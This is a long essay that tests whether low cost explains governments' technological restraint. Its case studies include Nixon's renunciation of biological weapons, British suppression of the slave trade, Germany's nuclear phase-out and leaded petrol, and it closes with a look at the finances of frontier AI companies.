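*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the council's meeting on 18 November. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, told the council that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. He added that nobody knew how an attack would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. He had already endorsed a study by the president's scientific advisers that recommended destroying the stocks.

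The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons. General Earle Wheeler, speaking for them, said the weapons were valuable mainly as a deterrent. Without them, the United States could answer a biological attack only with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear response might escalate the conflict. The agents and their delivery systems cost just $7 million a year. Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but if it closed, reopening it would take two to three years. The United States also had few ways to check what its enemies had.

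Wheeler argued against restraint by pointing to the low cost. The defence budget was around $80 billion, so $7 million a year was a small premium for insurance against a catastrophe. The Defense Department's later plan to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million would also have saved a trivial amount. The United States gave up little because the weapons offered so little, and the savings hardly mattered. The insurance was also worth less than Wheeler implied. The council's staff had noted that a full biological capability would require larger programmes than the existing ones, and Wheeler himself said that the stocks amounted to pounds, not tons.

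He did not press the point. Later in the meeting he said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal defensive research programme. Every other agency already supported that option.

The armed services had little to lose. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the services were reluctant to buy the weapons. A commander needs to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on how much of an agent it takes to infect a person. The army had measured this accurately for tularemia by infecting volunteers and then treating them with antibiotics, but as far as Meselson knows, the air force still did not buy the tularemia weapon.

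Laird and Nixon also stood to gain from renouncing biological weapons. Laird wanted to protect chemical weapons, which he considered necessary, from the unpopularity of biological ones. Nixon told the meeting that public relations were very important and asked for a positive statement that would show leadership. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. These motives favored the same decision as the military advice, so it is hard to tell which was decisive.

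Nixon also kept the option of making biological weapons again. His order confined the programme to defensive research but allowed the offensive research needed to work out what defences the country required. Wheeler estimated that a later president could have restarted production within about three years.

### Did the weapons work?

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". None of the microbes in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. Tucker also argues that secret field trials had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable in a wide range of conditions.

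In 1964 the military carried out 20 very large trials at night in the middle of the Pacific. In each, a jet sprayed a cloud of infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. The boats were spread over as much as 100 miles. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Tucker concludes that an attack on the population of a whole city was feasible.

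A steady breeze over open sea is easier to predict than the air in a city, and a monkey's dose is only a guide to a human's. DuBridge's doubts therefore had some basis, but Nixon overstated them. The trials did not address the other military objection, that the weapons act slowly. People who breathe in anthrax take days to fall ill. Such a weapon could kill a great many civilians but be of little use for stopping an army or answering an attack in time.

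Nuclear weapons already met the needs of a government that mainly wanted to deter attacks. They passed all four tests of a substitute because they performed better, the country had already paid for them, they were ready, and the government giving up biological weapons controlled them. But they were a strange substitute, because they were even more destructive than the weapons they replaced. Their advantage for the United States was that few other countries could afford them.

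Meselson says he saw the importance of this in 1963, when he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building for producing anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because the United States was developing a weapon that almost anyone could afford when it benefited from strategic weapons being too expensive for nearly everyone else.

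Suppose nuclear weapons already provide most of the protection, so biological weapons add only 2 units to American security, while each additional country that acquires biological weapons subtracts 10. Giving them up is then worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of keeping one country from acquiring them. This argument is stronger for deadlier weapons, because the United States loses more when they spread. The success of the Pacific trials was therefore a reason for restraint as well as a reason to doubt Nixon's public statements.

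Tucker thinks it plausible that American planners feared biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this reading, the renunciation was meant to mislead poorer countries into believing the weapons were not worth the effort. The evidence that this motivated Nixon is thin. Meselson made the argument in papers for Kissinger, but the minutes of the November meeting do not record anyone raising it.

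### Why Nixon kept chemical weapons

In the same review, the council's staff recorded the same objection to chemical weapons. Some officials argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, and that the threat of a nuclear reply might be more believable if the United States had no chemical weapons to use instead. Nixon did not give up chemical weapons, so having a nuclear substitute was not sufficient for restraint.

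Officials saw more use for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Nerve agents act quickly enough to affect a battle. Soldiers under chemical attack have to wear masks and cumbersome protective clothing, and replying in kind forces the enemy to do the same. It also gives a country a way to respond to a chemical attack without starting a nuclear war. Intelligence about Soviet biological weapons was very poor, but officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union had stronger chemical forces in Europe than the United States did. The American stockpile held about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents.

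The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the president's decisions into effect, abolished the combined term "chemical and biological warfare". Officials were instead to refer to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. The decisions closely matched how useful each weapon was.

| Weapon | How useful officials thought it was | What Nixon decided |
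|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Too slow and unreliable for retaliation | Give up all use and destroy the stocks |
| Incapacitating chemicals | Potentially useful, but no effective one in stock | Give up first use |
| Lethal chemicals | Necessary to deter a Soviet chemical attack | Give up first use, keep stocks for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Useful every day in Vietnam | Keep using them |

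The United States gave up little even by promising not to use lethal chemicals first. The staff estimated that preparing to strike first could easily cost eight to ten times what the country was spending on chemical weapons.

The United States kept tear gas, which its army was using in Vietnam. Many governments considered this use a violation of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. Nixon decided to ask the Senate to ratify the protocol but to declare that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, accepting diplomatic criticism in order to keep tear gas. But tear gas differed from biological weapons in more than its usefulness. It is much less horrifying than anthrax, and American police forces used it at home, as the attorney general pointed out at the meeting.

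### Toxins and the president's credibility

Nixon's announcement left out toxins, which did not clearly belong to either the chemical or the biological programme. They are chemicals and cannot reproduce, but at the time the only way to make them in quantity was to grow living organisms. In January 1970 Kissinger assembled officials to decide which rules should apply to them.

Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, said that a given amount of toxin could cover a larger area than the same amount of other chemicals. He thought so little work had been done on toxins that they "may prove to be the best thing we have". Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, was less impressed because masks gave good protection, toxins broke down in sunlight, and troops could be immunised against botulinum, the only lethal toxin then available as a weapon. Shellfish poison looked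 more dangerous, but nobody knew how to make it in bulk.

The officials offered Nixon three options. He could keep the right to make all toxins, keep the right to make only those that chemists could synthesise without living organisms, or give up all of them. Kissinger recommended the second option. He doubted that toxins would have much military use but did not want to abandon a new field before anyone knew what it could produce. He also worried about precedent, since critics would ask why a president who had renounced one kind of chemical weapon should keep the others.

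Nixon renounced all toxin weapons in February 1970. Meselson had written a memo for Kissinger that quoted a *Washington Post* writer asking how the president could renounce one terrible weapon only to accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the memo's section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon. Meselson gave this second-hand account of his own memo's influence more than fifty years later, but records from the time support it. At the January meeting, McRae warned that producing toxins would mean "getting into biological production by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, the head of the government's overseas information agency, thought it would undo the effect of the president's announcement.

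Nixon's decision to renounce toxins required little immediate sacrifice, so it contradicts the cost explanation less than it seems to, even though he gave up a more promising weapon to protect his renunciation of a less promising one. The United States had less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins in bulk and no facilities for making them in quantity, and chemical synthesis was at least three to five years away. Toxins were therefore only a possible future weapon, and Nixon's earlier announcement had made it politically harder to keep that possibility open by putting his reputation at stake. The first restrictions on CFCs also made the next ones easier, but they did so by encouraging firms to invent substitutes.

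Kissinger feared that the same pressure would eventually reach chemical weapons. Mauroni, an Air Force policy analyst who considers chemical weapons a useful deterrent, believes that it did. He complains that Congress's failure to treat the two kinds of weapon separately severely hampered efforts to modernise the chemical arsenal. If he is right, the military lost more by giving up biological weapons than the review had accounted for.

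### A treaty without inspections

In August 1969 Britain presented a draft convention in Geneva that covered only biological weapons. This made the treaty much easier for the United States to accept, because it was about to destroy its biological weapons but would have resisted a ban that included its nerve gas.

The draft treaty did not provide for inspections on national territory. If one country accused another of cheating, agencies under the United Nations would investigate. Some American officials worried that supporting such a treaty would weaken their objections to other agreements that nobody could verify. None of them recommended accepting the draft unchanged. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles and asked for safeguards. In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of biological and toxin weapons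 but permits defensive research. It came into force in 1975, still without a system of inspections.

If biological weapons added nothing to a nuclear arsenal, a country that secretly kept them would gain little against the United States, so catching cheats seemed less important. Nixon also assured the public that American intelligence would watch other countries' programmes. Yet Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had prepared to tell the November meeting that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited".

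Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the proposed agreement. It doubted that inspections would work and feared that they would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. Meselson thinks the fear for companies was exaggerated. He says the American drug industry's association had assumed that factory inspections would be harmful, but Roy Vagelos, who ran Merck, told him he would welcome them. Vagelos explained that the valuable secrets were in the research laboratories and that Merck already let the public visit its factories. One executive can't speak for a whole industry, but his answer suggests that the expected harm from inspections was partly a guess.

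### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it. Its biological weapons programme, which had begun in 1928, eventually grew far larger than any other country's. In 1979 the programme accidentally released anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Wampler describes this as the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons programme.

Helms's notes for the November meeting contained a warning that the Soviet government thought differently about biological weapons. Soviet doctrine treated chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, for use in retaliation during a general nuclear war. American officials considered biological weapons redundant in that situation. The American review's reasoning should have applied to the Soviet Union too, since it also had nuclear weapons and the microbes took just as long to work.

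Suspicion may also have played a part. Wampler reports that the Soviets came to suspect that the United States had never really stopped, and there was some basis for this. In January 1970 Kissinger asked whether another country could tell a purely defensive programme from a full one, and Vannoy answered that it could not without fairly thorough inspections. The CIA then kept a small stock of forbidden agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, until a Senate investigation exposed it in 1975. The stock can't explain why the Soviet programme began, and it was exposed three years after the treaty was signed, but the exposure would have made American assurances harder to believe.

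Barrett's ten identical countries all held back without a treaty when each had little enough to lose by doing so. But if one of them valued the weapon so highly that it would lose more than it gained by giving it up, it would keep the weapon, however little the other nine sacrificed. The United States had little to lose, which explains why Nixon could act without waiting for the Soviet Union, but this was no evidence that the Soviet Union would follow.

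A treaty can still influence a government that nobody can inspect. Meselson credits this argument to a friend, a former Soviet negotiator on chemical weapons. The friend said that when officials meet to consider a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. A treaty strengthens that person's case, because leaders who are caught lying lose the trust they need for other negotiations. This was not enough to stop the Soviet programme.

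Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, thinks the Soviet violation proves that Nixon was naive, and calls the decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Tucker finds this much too harsh and believes that many more countries would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. That belief cannot be tested. But Regis's criticism would be stronger if American weapons could have prevented the Soviet programme, which had existed for decades while the United States still had them.

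## When has cost failed to predict what governments did?

CFCs and biological weapons mostly fit the cost explanation, but they are a weak test of it because they are the examples usually chosen to illustrate it. If cost decides what governments do, they should rarely practise costly forbearance, which means keeping up restraint despite giving up large benefits. They should also rarely put off restraint that costs next to nothing. Yet Britain paid heavily for sixty years to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, and the United States let motorists burn leaded petrol for half a century after engineers had found other ways to improve fuel.

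### What Britain paid to suppress the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is good evidence of how much a government will give up. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It is poor evidence on why governments act before they are certain of a danger, because the slave trade was a business rather than a technology, and its harm was obvious without research.

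Britain dominated the slave trade when Parliament banned it in 1807. British ships had carried 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in those colonies. The navy and the Foreign Office also tried to make other countries stop the trade, but did not completely succeed until 1867.

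By adding up eight kinds of loss, Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, many of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
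| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Business lost in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The gap of 0.17 equals the loss of exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the gap, but they may have left that item out of the total because it overlapped with the supplies sold to slave traders.

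Most of the total is forgone trade, which is also the least certain part. Over sixty years, merchants who had sold goods to slave traders could sell something else, and ships that had carried sugar could carry cotton. If the estimate counts all the lost business as lost income, it is too high. The £20 million in compensation went to slave owners, many of whom lived in England, so some of it only moved money between Britons. But even a quarter of the estimate would be a lot. For comparison, between 1975 and 1996 wealthy countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in development aid that did not have to be spent on the donor's own goods.

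The relative cost was also high, because Britain's rivals continued the trade. In the first 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Slave traders avoided British patrols by sailing under other countries' flags, and between 1811 and 1850 they took an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade. This is a severe case of leakage, and a government that cared only about material gain would have given up. Britain instead increased its patrol off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. It quarrelled with France and the United States over the right to search ships, and in 1850 it fought a short undeclared war against Brazil.

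Opponents of abolition in Britain publicised its costs energetically, and some supporters accepted them openly. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Officials projected that the compensation of 1833 would require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Abolitionist leaders did play down the cost of each new step, and they wrongly expected other countries to follow. Misplaced optimism may help explain why Britain began the campaign, but it can't explain why Britain continued for decades after other countries had failed to follow.

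### Why British politicians kept going

Much of the campaign's support came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the official Church of England. Many of them believed that God would punish Britain for tolerating slavery. They also linked slavery to the corruption of the aristocracy and the official church, which kept Dissenters out of universities and public office. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this domestic grievance made them willing to bear the cost of ending slavery. Most Britons had come to oppose slavery out of sympathy for distant strangers by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone had acted on it.

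The Dissenters were never close to a majority. In 1807 their three largest groups made up about 3.5 percent of adults. They succeeded because politicians who did not share their zeal needed them, an arrangement that Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two factions vote for each other's favourite measures. The "saints" in Parliament agreed only about slavery, so they had no votes on other measures to trade. A party that helped them gained only popularity and a better reputation.

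Abolishing the slave trade was politically useful to British conservatives in 1807. They faced demands to widen the vote and to give Catholics equal rights, both of which threatened their own position, whereas abolition did most of its damage overseas. The planters and slave traders could count on only about 20 to 36 firm supporters in the House of Commons. After the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, more than the gap between the two main parties in national elections, which ranged from 4 to 16 percent of the vote. A government that lost their support by abandoning the campaign against the slave trade therefore risked losing power. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to remove the extra duty on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown. Thirty-three of its own members of Parliament deserted it, and the government fell.

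*The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Gwee and Tan seem to give principle more credit than Kaufmann and Pape do, but the two findings are compatible, because members who oppose slavery will often vote the same way as members who fear antislavery voters.

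Britain did change its policy because of cost once, in 1846. Protection for sugar from the British colonies was costing consumers more than £5 million a year, and Parliament removed it after a public campaign for cheaper food. Sugar production and demand for slaves then rose in Brazil and Cuba. British voters apparently accepted a large cost when it was spread across trade and taxes, but fewer accepted one they noticed whenever they bought sugar.

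The campaign is strong evidence against the idea that governments hold back only when it costs society little. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they hold back when the people deciding have little to lose, because for most of the period British ministers risked more by ending the campaign than by continuing it. But the Dissenters, who were among the people deciding, paid higher taxes and sugar prices like everyone else. Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because it was the most extreme they could find, and they know of no other clear example.

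### Germany replaces reactors with coal

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power is a modern case of restraint that was expensive for society. Around 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens planned to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks, and by May the government had restored the 2022 deadline. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed at once, and the last three closed in April 2023. Germany had never had a major nuclear accident, so it acted early, at least with respect to its own reactors.

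In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used a machine-learning model trained on hourly power-plant records to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

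People often quote a higher figure from the working paper of the same title. There, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) put the cost at $12 billion a year and attributed more than 70 percent of it to deaths from air pollution. An intermediate version in Jarvis's doctoral thesis, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), helps to explain why the estimate fell. It puts the yearly cost at about €3 billion, made up as follows:

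- €1.19 billion for producing and importing electricity
- €1.82 billion for about 700 deaths from air pollution
- €0.13 billion for illness from air pollution
- minus €0.17 billion for nuclear waste and accident risk that Germany avoided

Deaths therefore account for about 60 percent of the total in the thesis, where Jarvis values each death at €2.56 million. The $12 billion estimate went with 1,100 deaths a year, which implies at least $7.6 million for each. Much of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from the thesis's lower death toll and lower value for each life. When Jarvis varied his assumptions, the cost ranged from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion, mainly because of the value he assigned to a life. The death toll is also uncertain, since a second method, based on pollution monitor readings, gave just under 400 deaths a year. The thesis totals exclude the damage from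 an extra 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because the European Union caps emissions from power plants and Jarvis assumed that other emitters had to cut theirs to compensate.

Jarvis also worked out how dangerous the reactors would have had to be to justify closing them. At €3 billion a year, closing them about ten years early would cost roughly €63 billion over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. A high estimate of the damage from Fukushima is €640 billion. By the simple decision rule, the phase-out was worth its cost only if the reactors had about a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident on that scale during those years, which is far higher than experts believed. A government that particularly feared catastrophes might accept the cost at a lower probability. Even so, the German government accepted a large cost to avoid a danger that most analysts thought was small.

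Closing the reactors did the German government little political harm. The reactors had brought in about €2.1 billion a year, but keeping them open would have required expensive refurbishment, and Jarvis found almost no change in nuclear profits after accounting for that expense. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many coal plants, which became more profitable. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only about 3 percent. Burning more fossil fuels may have killed hundreds of people each year, but nobody could identify the victims. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), the decision ignored these health effects. The article compares this with traffic accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France but cause less emotion than plane and train crashes because they are scattered.

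Coal's cost hardly changed between Merkel's extension of the reactors' lives and her reversal, but nuclear power had come to seem more dangerous, and a government risked losing more votes by defending it. Public support for the phase-out remained high, at 81 percent in 2015.

Coal gave the German government a replacement for the electricity from nuclear power, but it was not a true substitute, because in ordinary operation it kills far more people than nuclear power does.

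### Value that no one could collect

Governments and companies have declined to pursue other technologies that could be worth far more than Germany's reactors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each case, someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or harms to others.

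One case is geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. Aircraft could spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By mid-century, the benefits could reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for the world, and at least tens of billions for a large country. If the risks were small, a large country would gain by acting alone, and a treaty to restrain it would be hard to keep.

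No country has deployed solar geoengineering. Governments say that nobody has shown it is safe, but most climate scientists have opposed the research that could show whether it is, and environmental groups have campaigned against even small experiments. For decades, scientists treated the subject as taboo. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. A few hundred researchers had held back a technology that might be worth trillions, and most of them risked more by studying it than by leaving it alone.

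However, these estimates in the trillions are forecasts. Most of the damage from warming has not yet happened, so governments have lost little so far by waiting. The estimates also assume that geoengineering would work safely, which is the point in dispute.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose, so they can learn whether it works without waiting for people to catch the disease by chance. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, but they began the first one for COVID-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that challenge trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier.

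The group estimates in the summary that this would have been worth many thousands of lives and "billions or trillions of dollars". The table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The higher figures depend on how many months the trials would have saved and how fast factories could have made the doses, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

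Ethics committees that approve medical research have good reason to be cautious. People blame a committee if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it if thousands die because its refusal delayed a vaccine by a month. Safety regulators face the same imbalance, so they hold back even when society would gain by going ahead.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that it is unclear who could have collected the value. Suppose an earlier vaccine would have been worth $1 trillion to the world. Pfizer and Moderna could already sell every dose they made, and demand was not changing quickly, so a month's head start might have earned them little. A company that could have kept 1 percent of the value would have been tempted by $10 billion. The group can't say whether the temptation in these cases was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, though it expects AI companies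 to find it easier to keep the value they create.

If nobody could collect the value, nobody was strongly tempted, and the cases support the cost explanation as long as "cost" means the cost to those who decide. This doubt applies to some cases more than others. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with nuclear power, and electricity companies and their customers would keep much of that. Governments pay for public health and lose support when epidemics drag on, so they had their own reason to want vaccines sooner.

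Restraint can also make its own cost look smaller than it is, as it has with nuclear power. Like most technologies, reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter rules slowed construction, and companies had fewer chances to learn. AI Impacts reports that safety rules have made American plants ten times as expensive to build. A government that looks at today's prices may conclude that it gives up little by doing without reactors, although earlier restraint is one reason the prices are so high. Restraint came to look cheaper because reactors stopped improving, whereas with CFCs it became cheaper because firms improved the substitutes.

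### Leaded petrol was cheap to replace and slow to go

Petrol can ignite too early inside an engine, a problem called knocking that makes the engine rattle and lose power. In 1921 a team at General Motors under Thomas Midgley, who later introduced CFCs as refrigerants, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon prevented it. The team already knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. Refiners could also reduce it by making better petrol, and the American company Amoco sold unleaded premium petrol for decades.

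In the 1920s, alcohol did reasonably well as a substitute for lead on performance and readiness, although a fuel company had to add a large share of it to each gallon, compared with a tiny amount of lead. The bigger difference was who could profit. General Motors could patent the use of lead in petrol, but anyone with a still could make alcohol, so the companies that chose the fuel had little to gain from selling alcohol. In 1924, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company to sell the lead additive, which DuPont manufactured.

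Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after exposure to the lead additive used in gasoline, and others died at plants elsewhere. Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, suspended sales while the surgeon general, who headed the American public health service, asked a committee of experts to investigate. After a short study of drivers and garage workers, the committee reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to keep studying the question, but the government did not. For the next forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the lead industry. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and did no harm below a certain level.

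During those years, nobody in government had both the power to restrict leaded petrol and a strong reason to do so. The workers' deaths were dramatic, but they happened inside factories that could improve their ventilation. The harm to the public was slow and hard to see. A child who breathed exhaust fumes might lose a few IQ points, and no parent could trace the loss to leaded petrol.

The shift away from leaded petrol in the 1970s began with limits on other exhaust pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and car makers chose to meet its limits with the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. General Motors, a powerful company that had profited from lead before selling its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed the substitute, unleaded petrol, for its new cars. The EPA required large filling stations to sell it from 1974. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead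 in their other petrol on health grounds, and Ethyl challenged the order in court and lost in 1976.

The modest first cuts also strengthened the case for further restriction by producing better evidence of harm. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. Until then, the industry could argue that people took in most of their lead from food and other sources.

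By the mid-1980s, restricting lead in petrol was cheap compared with the benefits. In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90 percent, from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1. Its analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated that the cut would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986, in 1983 dollars. Americans bought more than 100 billion gallons of petrol a year, so the cost was around half a cent a gallon. The EPA put the benefits at about $7.8 billion.

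About three-quarters of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, and the evidence for this effect was new and disputed. Without them, the remaining benefits were still more than three times the cost. Motorists would save nearly $200 million on fuel and about $900 million on maintenance, because lead corrodes exhaust pipes and fouls spark plugs. On these figures, the country would have gained even if lead had been harmless to health. But each driver would save only a few dollars and might never notice, while refiners had to pay to change their plants.

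The estimate of half a cent a gallon applies to 1986. An early ban would have cost more, because refining improved a great deal between the 1920s and 1986. By the 1950s, refiners had better methods of making high-quality petrol, and a ban would probably not have cost much more than half a cent a gallon. The United States still waited another twenty years to begin.

American filling stations stopped selling leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996. Many poorer countries took longer, although the substitute was in everyday use and the evidence of harm was overwhelming. Some had old refineries, often state-owned, that needed new equipment. Innospec, the chemical company that sold the lead additive, also fought to keep its last customers. In 2010 it admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq, and some of the Iraqi bribes were meant to make a rival additive fail a test. Algeria, the last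 country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### Low cost helps, but to whom?

The table compares these cases with the two earlier ones, CFCs and biological weapons. "Deciders" means the people or organisations who could have blocked restraint.

| Case | Cost to society | Cost to deciders | Substitute | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Low compared with the benefits | Low in the United States, higher for European producers | Ready for most of the first cuts | Early |
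| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | Low | Low | Nuclear weapons | Before large-scale use in war |
| Slave trade, Britain, 1807–67 | High, perhaps 1.8 percent of income a year | Low for ministers, real for voters | Free labour, which cost more | Long after the harm began |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | High, €3–8 billion a year | Low | Mostly coal, which was more harmful | Before a major accident in Germany |
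| Geoengineering | Possibly trillions a year by mid-century | Low so far | Cutting emissions, which is slower | Before first use |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 | Possibly trillions in total | Low | Ordinary trials, which are slower | Before any harm |
| Leaded petrol, United States | Negative by 1985 | High for lead producers and refiners | Alcohol, then better refining | Fifty years late |

Low cost to society is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Britain and Germany both held back at great expense. Yet leaded petrol stayed on sale when removing it would have saved money, and European governments refused to ban CFC sprays that their own firms had already replaced in the United States. A cheap substitute reduces the losses that opponents can complain about, but it does not make anyone in power care about the danger.

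The cost to the deciders fits the cases better. In most of them, the people who could have blocked restraint lost little by accepting it, or had begun to gain from it. American policy on lead changed when car makers needed unleaded petrol, and British ministers continued their campaign when abandoning it might have brought down the government. But cost to the deciders is still an incomplete explanation, because people who lose nothing by acting may still see no reason to act. Fukushima and the ozone hole changed what governments did by making the danger look larger, while the cost of restraint stayed roughly the same.

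To test this version, historians would have to measure decision-makers' losses separately from their decisions, for example by counting marginal seats or company profits. A few cases chosen because they were striking cannot settle the question, but they suggest that low cost makes early restraint more likely without guaranteeing it. They also suggest that a forecast should start with who would bear the cost.

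## What would it cost to hold AI back?

The firms that would lose most from restraint on artificial intelligence now publish or leak a good deal about their finances. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies sell frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Their combined revenue was still less than half a percent of what the American economy produces in a quarter.

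In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It was the largest offering in history, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By 4 December the shares had risen 45 percent above the offering price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). That valued Anthropic at almost $2.2 trillion, about 32 times its annualized third-quarter sales. Most of what restraint could take from investors is therefore income that the company has not yet earned and may never earn. OpenAI's sales, for example, stopped growing for two months that autumn without any new regulation, and ended November about 20 percent below the company's target.

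### Who would lose

Anthropic's seven founders control it through a company they organised. That company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, which gives them more legal room to hold back than directors of an ordinary company have.

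Much of the money belongs to firms without a vote. At the offering price, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic was worth $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent was worth $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell its models to their own cloud customers for a fee. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia, TSMC and other chip companies bought shares alongside the public offering. If governments restrained frontier AI, these firms would lose money both as owners and as suppliers.

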